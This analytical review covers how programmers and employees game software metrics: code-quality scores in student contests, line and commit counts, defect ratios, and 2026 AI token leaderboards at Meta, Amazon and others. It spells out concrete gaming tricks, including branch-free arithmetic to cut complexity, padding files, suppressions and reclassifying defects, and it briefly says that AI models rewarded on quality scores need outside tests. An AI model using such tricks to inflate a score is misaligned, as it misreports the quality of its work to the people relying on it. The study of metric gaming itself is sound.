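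Cognitive complexity, SonarSource's measure that penalizes nested decisions, was worse in the contest year. Crespo and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so they report no significant result, and they say the sample was too small to draw a conclusion. A small sample can hide a real difference, but it is a poor explanation for a large difference in the wrong direction. A test for a difference in either direction would put the probability of one this large arising by chance below one in a thousand.

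Their other explanation is better. The two years had different assignments, and one system may need more decisions than another. The table fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that effort moves toward whatever earns the reward, since three of the four metrics in the score improved while complexity, which mattered only after five other tie-breaks, got worse. But the table would look much the same if the second assignment had been more intricate.

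The team that finished first on the leaderboard received no prize, because it had not programmed every function in the assignment. None of the contest's metrics measures whether a program does what the customer asked for. Leaving functions out may have helped the team's score, because a smaller program has less room for duplication. If the contest used SonarQube's complexity total for the whole project, a smaller program would also have had an advantage in the complexity tie-break. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the team ran out of time or chose to improve its score instead of finishing the assignment.

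In Prause and Jarke's experiment, Team A lost some of its software's functionality in a late jump to a score of 10. Its members had fixed style violations in a hurry and found the software broken just before they had to present it. They needed only a 9, but tried to remove every violation because they had no time for a second attempt. Prause and Jarke attribute the accident mainly to weak organization, and instructors who had not seen the scores also judged Team A the less organized of the two teams. Team B had explicit advice to make its fixes gradually and had no such accident.

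Prause and Jarke conclude that their scheme causes no undesirable social effects. That seems generous, because one of only two teams broke its product, and a member of that team spent a whole night working on violations after misreading the instructions. At the end of the period, he complained that the conventions were driving him mad. Weeks later, he said he had come to appreciate the more readable code and was sorry to see it deteriorate after the reward ended.

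In a questionnaire, both teams rated how much the readability of their code had improved, on a scale of 1 to 5. Team A, which had the perfect score of 10, gave an average rating of 3.1, while Team B, which never reached 10, gave 4.3. The ratings therefore put Team B ahead, although Team A had the higher score. This isn't conclusive, because the seventeen respondents were rating their own work and Team A liked the scheme less, which may have affected its answers. But it is the only evidence in these experiments that compares a rewarded score with anybody's opinion of the code.

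Some developers said a high score might not mean readable code, because Checkstyle flagged stray spaces at the ends of lines but couldn't check whether a variable had a sensible name. Others found that the code became easier to read and that the required comments helped.

### Shortcuts the rules allowed

None of these experimenters reports looking for metric gaming, but their rules show where it could have happened.

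In the C course, a student could lower cyclomatic complexity by replacing decisions with arithmetic. The usual way to find the larger of two numbers, a and b, is an "if" statement, which gives the function a complexity of 2. C treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the expression

a × (a > b) + b × (a <= b)

gives the same answer without an "if", and the complexity falls to 1. Most readers would find it harder to follow. Because students could resubmit without limit and keep their best figure, they could try such tricks at no risk. The fall in complexity might also have come from simpler solutions, which is what the teachers wanted, and the number alone doesn't show which.

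Teams could exploit the last tie-break in the Valladolid contest, which favoured the team with the most Javadoc comments (structured notes that describe Java code). Crespo and colleagues consider more comments better only if the comments are good, but SonarQube measures their quantity. Five teams had perfect scores, so they had an obvious reason to write more comments. The rise in comment density was one of the study's five significant improvements. It is the least convincing of the five, because Heitlager and colleagues had found no relation between the number of comments and maintainability in their clients' systems.

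Students launched the scans that fed the leaderboard, but for the study the instructors scanned every project again with the same settings. A team that had changed its settings to exclude its worst file would therefore have gained nothing in the final comparison. Suppression comments in the code would still have hidden issues from the second scan, and Crespo and colleagues don't report how many such comments there were. The shared settings also skipped every file whose name began with "View", because a design tool generated those files. A student could have hidden handwritten code by giving its file such a name, although there is no sign that anyone did.

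Crespo and colleagues also avoided a worse incentive by rewarding programmers for keeping technical debt low rather than for removing it. A programmer who earns points for each problem fixed can write bad code, then earn points by cleaning it up.

Programmers could have raised their scores by padding files in Prause and Jarke's scheme, because its formula, like Pylint's, divides violations by the amount of code. Adding enough clean lines to double the length of a file that scored 8 would raise its score to 9, the reward threshold. Even comments would help, because the formula counts all non-empty lines. But padding can't explain Team A's score of 10, which requires zero violations regardless of the file's length. The team must have dealt with every violation that Checkstyle reported.

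Much of that work was probably mechanical. Prause and Jarke told both teams that common programming environments can correct many style problems automatically, and developers who used those functions reported little extra effort. Automatic formatting is a legitimate way to follow a layout rule, but it changes how code looks without anyone having to understand it. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the programmers had thought about the people who would read their code.

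Another weakness of the personal scores was that they could include teammates' work. As the deadline approached, both teams let certain members specialize in repairing other people's code. The developer who hated the conventions reached the threshold because his teammates fixed his files the day before. The rules allowed this and the code did change, so it wasn't gaming. But his score no longer reflected how he programmed, and a manager who used it in a performance review would have credited him with their work.

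### Telling improvement from gaming

In these experiments, attaching a prize or a ranking to a target changed the targeted score, and this happened with three different metrics. Prause and Jarke provide the most persuasive evidence of this effect because each team's scores rose when the target applied. However, they studied only two teams, and they describe the assignment of developers as manual in one passage and random in another. None of the experiments compared a penalty with having no target.

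The evidence that the code improved is much weaker, because the experimenters mostly judged success by the number they had rewarded. Crespo and colleagues checked whether the winning team had met the assignment's requirements, but they didn't have anyone judge whether the code was clearer. They suggest that future studies interview participants to understand their behaviour, though students who gamed the contest would have a reason to hide it.

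Nearly all the participants were students, and most could abandon the code once they had their grade. By the ownership argument, this should make gaming more tempting for them than for programmers who will maintain the code. But a third of a grade is a small reward compared with a salary or a promotion. The results could therefore overstate or understate how much gaming happens in companies.

A technique that works in a classroom can fail on a large project. In a series of trials at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Basili and colleagues tested a method of finding defects by reading code. It worked well for students and even better for professional programmers working on modules of 200 to 300 lines. It also succeeded on two live projects inside NASA. But it brought no improvement when a contractor used it on a project of 160,000 lines. It worked on the contractor's next project only after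 the researchers added a meeting every two weeks, which changed the organization around the technique but not the technique itself. The effect of code-quality targets depends at least as much on the organization, since the pressure to meet them comes from managers, colleagues and pay.

A better experiment would keep the rewarded score separate from the test of quality. Researchers could assign teams at random to work with or without a target, on the same assignment and with the same tools. Afterwards, programmers who had never seen the code, and didn't know which teams had the target, would each add a feature or fix a bug. The researchers would measure how long this took and how many mistakes they made. They would also count suppressions, exclusions and comments that merely repeat the code. (Researchers who reward AI models for quality scores need a similar outside test.)

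If the target improves the code, the strangers should work faster on the high-scoring programs. If programmers are gaming the metric, the score should rise while the strangers' times stay the same or get longer. A third group of teams could get the same target plus an explanation of what the metric is for. If their code is easier to change than the code of teams given only the number, some of the trouble was misdirected effort rather than deliberate gaming. Prause and Jarke had two teams of similar skill working in the same language on the same kind of application, which is most of what a small version of this experiment would need. At the end of the project, each team could have tried to add a feature to the other's code.

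## Reports from companies that ranked lines of code, commits or AI use

Company employees, who have more at stake than students, have openly described gaming metrics, at least those that measure how much work they do rather than how well they do it. Their accounts cover lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes to a program) and, most recently, AI use. Most are recollections or anonymous interviews, so they are better evidence of how people game a metric than of how often they do it.

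### Lines of code at Apple and IBM

In early 1982, the team writing software for Apple's Lisa computer was trying to ship within six months. Its managers asked every engineer to report on a form each Friday how many lines of code they had written that week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics software, QuickDraw, thought this was silly. He had just rewritten part of QuickDraw to run six times faster with 2,000 fewer lines, so he entered −2,000. After a few more weeks, the managers stopped asking him for the form.

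This account comes from Andy Hertzfeld, who later worked with Atkinson on the Macintosh team. Shustek (2010), in *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, condenses it with Hertzfeld's permission, and MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reprints a fuller version, so both rely on him alone. Shustek also quotes Atkinson on how he worked, but not on the form. Atkinson would rewrite whole sections to make them clearer, and he believed that smooth code took at least five rewrites. A weekly line count would make an engineer who worked this way look idle. The Macintosh version of QuickDraw has 17,101 lines, so cutting 2,000 was substantial work.

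Atkinson honestly reported a number that made the target look absurd, and Shustek doesn't mention what the other engineers wrote on their forms, so the story contains no example of gaming.

In PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, from a documentary series on the personal computer industry, Steve Ballmer gives a first-hand account of IBM, where he says counting "K-LOCs", or thousands of lines of code, was a religion. When IBM wanted to base the pay for OS/2 on this count, Microsoft objected that a developer with a good idea might do a 20,000-line job in 4,000 lines. At a fixed price per line, the shorter program would earn a fifth as much.

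Ballmer was arguing Microsoft's side of a partnership that ended badly. Jim Cannavino, who ran IBM's personal computer division, also appears in the programme. He blames the management of OS/2 and the contracts that gave Microsoft most of the control, and doesn't mention lines of code. Ballmer describes what IBM wanted, which may not be what the final contract contained, and he doesn't claim that anyone padded a program to earn more.

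The accounts of the form at Apple and the counting at IBM each rely on one person's memory. According to folklore, programmers at such companies filled their code with useless lines to look productive. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, repeats the claim that people can easily game a line count with boilerplate (standard, repetitive code) or throwaway code, but he doesn't name a company where they did. The two stories are good evidence that managers set these targets, but they don't show how most programmers responded.

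### A commit count on display

*Gaming the system*, by the programmer Mark Needham, is a more useful account because he watched his own team react to a screen that showed how many commits each person had made that day. The team had moved to Git, a system for storing successive versions of a program, which lets programmers commit changes on their own machines and later "push" them to a shared copy. The screen was meant to show who had started committing before they had something to share and who still waited until they did. Small commits also make a project's history easier to follow.

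The number of commits rose visibly, and Needham considers the effect mostly positive because people tended to push often. But a couple of times, someone made 10 or 15 commits during the day, pushed them all at the end and went straight to the top of the ranking. Their colleagues had to reconcile a whole day's changes at once. Others gained commits by breaking the build (the automatic process that turns source code into a working program) and committing again to repair it, which scored two for a change that would have scored one if it had been right the first time.

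It isn't clear that either was deliberate. Fifteen commits count the same whether a programmer pushes them hourly or all at once, so saving them up didn't raise the day's total. Those programmers were committing locally, as the display was designed to encourage, but they weren't sharing their work promptly, which it didn't measure. Needham planned to combine the two in a new metric.

At its own request, his team also displayed its total story points, which are estimates of the size of each piece of work. Points mattered more than commits because they were a large part of how others judged the team. Afterwards, the team met or nearly met its planned total every week, which it had done only some of the time before. Some of the improvement came from extra effort, as people occasionally stayed two or three hours late on the last day to finish a piece of work. But Needham also thought estimates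 had become more cautious, perhaps subconsciously, and a larger estimate earns more points for the same work. People also tended to postpone technical tasks near the deadline, as the multitask model would predict for work that earns no points.

This is one person's impression of one team over about a month, without figures. It does show that displaying a number can change what people do even when, as Needham says of the commit count, nobody is judged by it.

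### Meta's token ranking

In 2026, several large companies displayed rankings of employees by the number of AI tokens they used. Tokens are the units of text that an AI model reads and writes, each about four characters long. The rankings measure activity rather than code quality, since an engineer can use a billion tokens without producing any code. But they show how professional programmers behave when an employer watches a number that is easy to raise. The practice of raising one's token count is called "tokenmaxxing".

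At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each on average. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, an average of more than 100,000 tokens a second, which only many AI agents working in parallel could use. The ranking couldn't show whether the agents were doing anything useful.

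Gergely calculates that a month of Meta's token use would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, though Meta probably paid much less. Munis assumes a price of $5 per million tokens, which gives about $300 million for the whole company and $1.4 million for the top user.

A few engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues ran an internal agent that used up tokens with little result. They said that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that anyone could see this in their prompt logs. One engineer also linked some outages to careless AI-generated code, apparently from someone who cared more about volume than the product. This is the most direct claim that chasing AI use made software worse, but it is one person's guess about a colleague's motives.

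The Claudeonomics leaderboard disappeared two days after The Information, a technology news site, revealed it. Gergely suspected that Meta had noticed the waste, but the reason given in the closing notice was the leak of the data. Meta told Munis that the employee had acted alone and that the company had not requested the leaderboard. Meta still tracks software engineers' token use on a separate official dashboard.

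One long-serving engineer had another theory, that Meta wanted employees to use AI more because recordings of that use could help train its next coding model. This fits poorly with Meta's statement that an employee built the leaderboard independently, although the company could still have welcomed the data.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has defended heavy token use, saying that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if he is right, this example doesn't show that ranking engineers by token use identifies the good ones, because anyone can run up a high count by leaving agents running.

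### Staying off the bottom

Microsoft has had a leaderboard of employees' AI token use since January 2026. Gergely found that the top five included "distinguished" engineers, a very senior rank at which people had generally written little code before. Vice presidents who spend most of the day in meetings made the top 20. AI may have let them program again, or they may have wanted to set an example.

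The Microsoft engineer who described tokenmaxxing to Gergely had no interest in reaching the top. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security and didn't want to look like someone who used too little AI. This engineer's methods were to:

- ask an AI tool questions that the internal documentation already answers, which takes ten times as long
- have it build a prototype of a feature nobody intends to pursue, prompt it a few more times and throw the result away
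- give every job to an agent, even when doing it by hand would be much faster, and then watch it fail.

The first and third slow down real work, so the cost to the company goes beyond the bill for tokens.

The same engineer said that Microsoft's dashboards track the percentage of code that AI writes. That number is closer to a code metric because it depends on what the program contains. A programmer could raise it by handing easy edits to an agent, as this engineer already did, or by keeping an AI tool's answer when a shorter one would do. The engineer didn't describe doing anything specifically to raise the percentage or mention a required value.

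An engineer at Salesforce said the company expected employees to spend a minimum amount on AI tools. A small program on each Mac showed employees that minimum and their own spending, updated every 15 minutes. One week the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, two coding tools. There were also monthly maximums of $250 and $170, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had dropped them. Developers responded by asking the tools to build things that were unrelated to their jobs and that they would never ship.

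A fixed minimum should limit waste, since nobody gains by going far beyond it, but Salesforce also let employees look up what any colleague had spent. According to the engineer, many checked their peers' figures and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed 5% above last month's average, spending would rise 5% a month and be about 80% higher after a year, even if nobody wanted to spend the most.

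### Amazon and the number that did not count

Amazon's target was for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit* treats how intensively people use AI as easy to game, but not how many people adopt it. People could game a weekly-use target too, but presumably one pointless prompt a week would be enough, which uses few tokens. Amazon had also begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards, and a ranking by tokens sets no point at which a developer has used enough.

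In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told employees that the counts would not affect their performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that several employees told the newspaper they worried managers were watching the counts anyway. One said "Managers are looking at it," according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

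They had some reason to think so. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* includes interviews with Amazon employees who admitted to cheating, one of them after management complained that the employee used AI too little. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* describes what seems to be the same case and says the complaint came in a performance review. The employee automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work". Amazon's assurance could still have been narrowly accurate, because a token count may affect what a manager thinks of someone without being part of the formula for a rating.

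Austin's argument about dashboards predicts this. Employees can also inflate a token count at the company's expense. Executives at other companies encouraged the belief that AI use mattered. Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

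If the problem comes from what employees believe, limiting who can see the figures should work better than promising to ignore them. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon restricted who could see team-wide statistics.

Amazon closed the best-known of its leaderboards, KiroRank, on May 29, according to Fortune (2026). The official reason was that the ranking had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, seemed to confirm part of this. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* quotes him telling staff that the ranking was well intentioned but had created extra costs, and asking them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon also pointed out that employees had built KiroRank and that it was never an approved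 tool, but people still competed on it.

The evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Roytburg and The Decoder retell the Financial Times's reporting on MeshClaw, and both Munis and Gergely take Meta's totals from The Information. The separate testimony comes from a few unnamed employees, including one engineer at Microsoft and one at Salesforce, and journalists have good reason to quote the most striking cases. None of the reports gives the share of employees who inflated their counts or the share of tokens they wasted. Still, admitting to cheating makes an employee look bad, and Treadwell had little reason to make his request if nobody was wasting tokens. So tokenmaxxing almost certainly happened at Amazon, but it could have been a habit of a few hundred people or of many thousands.

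### Checks on heavy use, and what changed later

Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025, the first that Gergely knows of. Farhan Thawar, the company's head of engineering, celebrated the people at the top, but later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that employees would stop competing for first place. The figures remain visible there and on employees' internal profiles, so the new name probably changed little.

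The checks behind the dashboard matter more. Thawar talks to the highest spenders about what they are doing, so it would be embarrassing to reach the top with pointless tasks. He has also found cost per token more interesting than total spending, because people with expensive tokens were often doing in-depth work. If someone's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off their access until they confirm that the jump was intentional. This has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. Such a limit can save a lot of money. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had not limited its employees' use.

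None of these checks would catch the Microsoft engineer, who aimed for an unremarkable total. Gergely considers Shopify a success, but that account comes from the executive in charge, while the accounts of Microsoft and Salesforce come from engineers subject to the metrics. Later, in September 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, who had earlier called using AI a baseline expectation, complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more work to review. Osmonbekov doesn't connect the slop to the dashboard, and a check on spending wouldn't necessarily detect it.

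Amazon replaced raw token totals with "normalised deployments". *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes this as a measure of engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is closer to what the company wants, but somebody has to decide which code is useful. If the measure counts deployments (releases of code into use), engineers could raise it by splitting one change into several.

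In October, Amazon sent its engineers and their managers a memo, which it also published, titled *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). It calls token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics, and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and, in the case of lines of code, make software more complex. The memo still defends them as measures, saying Amazon has found that they correlate well with the results that matter. One explanation it gives is that people who don't adopt AI or increase their "output metrics" are falling behind. If those output metrics are counts of code changes, the argument is partly circular, since the memo has just called such counts flawed.

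The memo advises managers to check whether teams among the heaviest 10% of users deliver more as their AI use rises, much as Thawar does at Shopify, and to find out why the lightest 10% aren't using AI effectively. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI is supposed to document the reasons and take them to a manager, and the memo says this will be treated as "a finding, not a failing". The engineer could avoid that conversation, with less work, by running an agent on unnecessary tasks.

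The memo also calls it appropriate to use these metrics, with care, when thinking about careers. But as Tilo points out, it doesn't specify whether the metrics are used in formal reviews or promotion decisions. Engineers still have to guess, as they did in May, when some were inflating their counts.

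## What developers, consultants and managers report about quality scores

Consultants who measure other companies' software have seen teams game quality metrics as well as counts of activity. *Getting What You Measure* (Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen, 2012) draws on 11 years of work at the Software Improvement Group, the Dutch firm where Heitlager and colleagues had criticized the maintainability index. In that time the firm carried out more than 200 investigations, each of a single version of a system, and tracked the development of more than 400 systems.

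### Changes that only please the metric

Bouwers and colleagues report that, in their experience, a metric moves toward the value managers want as soon as managers use it to evaluate a team. They consider this useful and advise displaying the metric next to the goal where the whole team can see both. But they also list four common mistakes. The most common is "treating the metric", which means changing a system only to improve a number.

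One sign is the reason developers give for a change. For example, one developer might tell another to restructure some code because "the duplication percentage is too high". A better reason would be that several copies of the same code are hard to maintain. A developer who gives the percentage as the reason may stop once it is low enough.

Their main example concerns parameters, the values that a caller passes to a method. A method with more than seven may be doing several jobs, in which case the team should split it. Or some of the parameters may belong together. If many methods take both a start date and an end date, the program probably needs a "date period" that holds the two. The invoice method below is invented, but the three ways of changing it are theirs:

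```java
// Original: eight parameters
Invoice bill(Customer customer, Date startDate, Date endDate,
             String street, String city, String postcode,
             double amount, String currency) { ... }

// Values moved into the class's fields: no parameters
class Billing {
    Customer customer;
    Date startDate, endDate;
    String street, city, postcode, currency;
    double amount;
    Invoice bill() { ... }
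}

// Values packed into a map: one parameter
Invoice bill(Map<String, Object> values) { ... }

// Related values grouped: four parameters
Invoice bill(Customer customer, DatePeriod period,
             Address address, Money price) { ... }
```

Moving the values into fields (variables that belong to the whole object) hides them. A caller now has to set all eight before asking for an invoice, and nothing warns a programmer who forgets one or leaves the previous customer's address in place. The map, which stores each value under a text label, has a similar problem, because a programmer who types "startdate" instead of "startDate" will get no error until the program runs.

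Grouping the values makes the code better because the DatePeriod class can check in one place that the period starts before it ends, and other methods can use the class.

The metric ranks these changes in the wrong order. The real improvement leaves four parameters, while the map leaves one and the fields leave none. A team ranked by its average number of parameters would score best by choosing the worst designs. A limit of seven would be less harmful, because all three versions pass it, but it would give no reason to prefer the good one.

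A programmer could also put all eight values into a single object called InvoiceData. That would keep the checks on names and types, but it wouldn't sort the values into related groups, and a reviewer could reasonably accept or reject it.

Bouwers and colleagues saw some developers move parameters around because they did not understand the goal. In the preprint, they write that others did it "to game the system on purpose". They advise talking to both groups and explaining what the metric is for. The article doesn't describe what happened after such conversations, including how many of these developers stopped once they understood the goal.

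The article is good evidence that professional programmers game metrics computed from code, because the consultants had access to both the code and the people who wrote it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it gives no counts. "Most common" is therefore an impression, and companies that pay for an investigation may have more trouble with their software than others. The firm also sells measurement, so it has a reason to blame bad results on misuse of metrics, but little reason to invent cases of gaming.

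Visser also co-wrote, with Heitlager, the firm's earlier proposal to use metrics that developers can easily influence. The number of parameters is one such metric, and five years later the firm reported that some developers changed it without improving the code.

### More metrics, or better use of them

Bouwers and colleagues recommend combining several metrics, since a small codebase can still be very complex. In one Java project, the methods that test whether two objects are equal were among the longest and most complex, and contained a lot of duplication. These methods use every field of a class, so the consultants concluded that several classes had the same long list of fields, which probably belonged in a new class.

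Nobody here was trying to improve the metrics, and they led someone to ask a question about the design, which is how Austin thought informational measurement should work. A team under pressure to improve the same three numbers might have split each long method in two and left the repeated fields alone.

When there are too many metrics, teams ignore them all. Some of the firm's clients installed a static analyzer without looking at its default settings. If the defaults forbid tab characters, the first scan can report hundreds of thousands of violations. A team may conclude that it will never reach zero and give up on the tool, even though an automatic formatter could quickly replace the tabs.

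Other teams switched off the checks that didn't suit them, fixed the problems the remaining checks found, and then gradually added stricter checks. At first this looks the same as switching off checks to pass a quality gate, because the settings file changes in the same way. The difference appears months later, in whether the team has turned the checks back on.

### When people supply the numbers themselves

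Static analyzers compute their metrics automatically, but many company metrics depend on employees to record the data. Umarji and Seaman (2008), in *Why do programmers avoid metrics?*, interviewed 12 members of the team that ran the metrics programme at a large multinational. The programme was thriving, but some employees resisted the standard procedures for collecting and reporting data. Part of the resistance came from acquired businesses that already had their own procedures. Some people complied grudgingly, while others avoided the work by "scripting and gaming of metrics", where scripting presumably means using a small program to produce the required data.

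These employees seem to have gamed the metric to get rid of a chore, not to earn a reward as incentive theory assumes. If so, removing the bonus from a metric won't always stop the gaming, since people may game a report just because they consider it pointless.

The interviewees collected the numbers, so they saw the gaming from outside and may have mistaken honest local practices for evasion. They also had an interest in presenting their programme as a success, so their admission that people gamed it is more believable. Twelve interviews at one company can't show how common the behaviour is.

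Douglas Hoffman, a consultant with 25 years in software quality, described gaming in much more detail. *The Darker Side of Metrics* (Hoffman, 2000) is about numbers that managers use to decide whether a product is ready for release. One is the ratio of defects found to defects fixed. When it falls below 1, developers are fixing defects faster than testers find them, and the product seems nearly ready.

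The ratio also falls when people stop reporting defects. Testers at one organization withheld reports to help developers under pressure to reduce the number of open defects. Elsewhere, testers waited until a fix was ready before recording the defect, which made the repair look fast. Many developers and testers kept "pocket lists" of defects they had not reported.

One manager publicly criticized anyone whose module had more than five open defects. The project had 40 modules, and afterwards its total never rose above 200, exactly five per module, and seldom fell below it. Real defects would not be spread so evenly, so the total reflected the manager's limit much more than the state of the software. Values that cluster just inside a limit are a useful sign of gaming because they can be seen in the data even when nobody admits to it.

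Hoffman also describes a contest between managers and staff over the rules:

| What people did to lower the defect count | How management responded |
|---|---|
| Deferred defects to a later release | Required them to justify each deferral in person |
| Merged defects as duplicates, in one case 25 unrelated reports into one | Reviewed every duplicate |
| Closed defects in bulk as "no fix intended" | Reviewed every change of category |
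| Left new reports unassigned, where the statistics didn't include them, until a fix was ready | |

Each new rule blocked one shortcut, and people switched to another. By the end, managers were reviewing every change of category and knew less than before about how many defects existed.

Testers could also lower the percentage of tests that can't run by splitting long tests into sections. Hoffman saw testers do this, turning a suite of ten 1,000-line tests into 200 tests of 50 lines each. If one of the original ten can't run, the figure is 10%, but if three of the 200 can't run, it is 1.5%, though the testing code is the same 10,000 lines. Padding a file to improve its Pylint score works the same way, since both increase the number that the score divides by.

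Hoffman changed details to protect the companies and combined observations from several of them, so the contest over the rules may not have happened at a single company. He says that metrics led to bizarre behaviour in every organization he had watched use them for more than a few years. But he was a quality consultant, and companies without problems had less reason to hire him.

Code metrics prevent some of this, because a programmer can't keep warnings on a private list once an analyzer has scanned the file. But suppressing a warning is much like reclassifying a defect, and excluding a file from the scan resembles leaving reports unassigned. Hoffman's contest suggests that a company that forbids suppressions should expect more exclusions, so it would have to watch both.

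### How many developers have a target to game

Teams can game a target only if one exists, so it matters how often managers set them. Besker, Martini and Bosch (2022), in *The use of incentives to promote technical debt management*, asked developers, architects and managers how their companies try to keep technical debt low. They received 258 complete responses, nearly all from seven companies in Scandinavia, and then interviewed 32 respondents in groups.

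Respondents rated four statements on a six-point scale. The middle column below leaves out those who only "somewhat" agreed:

| If technical debt is kept low, or isn't, "our team is or I am explicitly…" | Agree or strongly agree | Agree at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to keep it low | 33.7% | 60.3% |
| Rewarded for keeping it low | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| Penalized for not keeping it low | 6.5% | 17.5% |
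| Forced to keep it low, for instance before release | 6.8% | 15.6% |

Two respondents strongly agreed that they were rewarded, and a hundred strongly disagreed. Between about 7% and 18% of respondents clearly faced a reward, a penalty or a compulsory limit. The lower figure assumes that these three groups overlap completely and the higher that they don't overlap at all, because the paper doesn't report the overlap. Even at 18%, most respondents had no explicit target for technical debt that they could game.

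Even these low figures may be too high. None of the interviewees knew of any reward, penalty or compulsory rule for technical debt at their companies. Yet 35 respondents agreed at least somewhat that they were rewarded, and only 21 of all respondents came from outside the seven companies, so at least 14 people reported rewards at companies where the interviewees knew of none. Some may have counted a manager's praise, which several interviewees thought could be a reward in itself.

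The sample probably also exaggerates how common debt targets are elsewhere, because all seven companies had a stated goal of reducing their debt. But all of them also had compulsory rules on other matters, such as coding standards and testing. A quality gate that enforces a coding standard is a code-quality target, yet a developer who works under one might truthfully deny being forced to reduce technical debt. Employees may also try to raise a number that officially has no consequences, as happened with Amazon's token counts. The survey therefore puts an upper limit on how common gaming of formal debt targets could be, but not on gaming of analyzer scores in general.

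The interviewees in Besker and colleagues' 2021 preprint easily imagined ways to cheat. One pointed out that a developer could "introduce a large technical debt item and then refactor it" to collect the reward. Another noticed that if a programmer sees debt growing and fixes it before anyone has recorded it, there is nothing to reward. A bonus for removing debt would therefore encourage people to wait. Penalties also worried the interviewees, one of whom expected people to "sweep it under the carpet" and deny knowing about any debt.

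The speakers had never worked under these schemes, so their predictions can't establish that anyone behaves this way, but they do show that experienced developers see the loopholes immediately. Crespo and colleagues had avoided the first loophole in their student contest by rewarding low debt instead of debt removal.

Some interviewees disliked rewards on principle. One said that reducing technical debt should be a normal part of daily work and that a reward "sends the wrong signals", which is close to Austin's worry that external rewards weaken professional pride. All the interviewees thought that encouragement, such as training or time set aside for repairs in each work cycle, was highly effective. But one thought rewards would be the best way to keep debt down, and another wanted compulsory rules because developers rarely got the money for repairs otherwise. Besker and colleagues conclude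 that encouragement can significantly reduce technical debt, but they relied on people's opinions and didn't measure the debt in anyone's code.

### What managers think they encourage

Managers and developers also disagree about what managers encourage. Besker and colleagues asked 26 managers and 46 people in technical roles at one very large company. About 91% of the managers said they encouraged teams to avoid and remove technical debt, but only 46% of the technical staff felt encouraged by their managers, while 79% felt encouraged by their colleagues.

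The follow-up interviews suggest an explanation. Managers were thinking of small repairs that would help with the next feature, and they often set aside 10% or 20% of the team's time for these. Developers were thinking of large design problems, which need their own budget and usually get lower priority than new features.

This difference could make a debt score misleading even if nobody games it. A team with a few spare hours a week will fix small, easy problems and leave the large ones, which don't fit into the time available. The score will improve and the manager will believe the encouragement is working, but the developers will still be working with the same bad design.

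It also shows that the findings depend on whom researchers ask. If Besker and colleagues had surveyed only managers, they would have concluded that almost everyone at the company encouraged good code.

Scores computed from code rarely appear in published research on agile teams, which develop software in short cycles. *Using Metrics in Agile and Lean Software Development* (Kupiainen, Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2015) reviewed 30 studies, selected from 774 papers, of the metrics that such teams use in industry. The studies mentioned 102 metrics. The most influential were effort estimates and velocity, the amount of work a team completes in one cycle. Static-analysis violations appeared in one study and technical debt in another.

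Both of those studies reported that the metric helped motivate people. But Kupiainen and colleagues rated every study against 11 quality criteria, and the one on static-analysis violations met none, while the one on technical debt met two. Despite this thin evidence, they list technical debt among the five most important metrics, partly because their ranking doesn't depend only on how many studies mention a metric.

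The review can't show that code-quality targets are rare. Kupiainen and colleagues wanted to find metrics a team could use for its own purposes, so they left out metrics that managers used mainly to compare teams. They would have excluded a company that ranked its teams by SonarQube grade, even though gaming is most likely when teams are compared.

### Whether developers trust the numbers

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran the largest recent survey on trust in metrics. In 2025 it asked 4,240 developers whether the methods and metrics used to assess them accurately reflected their productivity and contribution. According to *The State of Developer Experience and Productivity*, 34% said yes, 36% said no and 30% weren't sure.

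JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) correctly says that 66% of developers don't believe or aren't sure that the metrics reflect their contribution. A post on JetBrains' research blog says that 66% "don't believe" it, which wrongly includes those who were unsure. Developers were almost evenly split between believing it, not believing it and being unsure.

The question was about productivity, which companies mostly measured without scores computed from code. When JetBrains asked 2,315 technical managers what their companies measured, the list of answers included developer satisfaction, how often teams release software and how many releases fail, but no maintainability or static-analysis score. A developer who distrusts a count of releases might have more or less faith in SonarQube.

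Developers' distrust of a metric isn't evidence of gaming either. They may have watched colleagues inflate it, or they may think it misses the help they give to teammates, and JetBrains didn't ask which reason applied.

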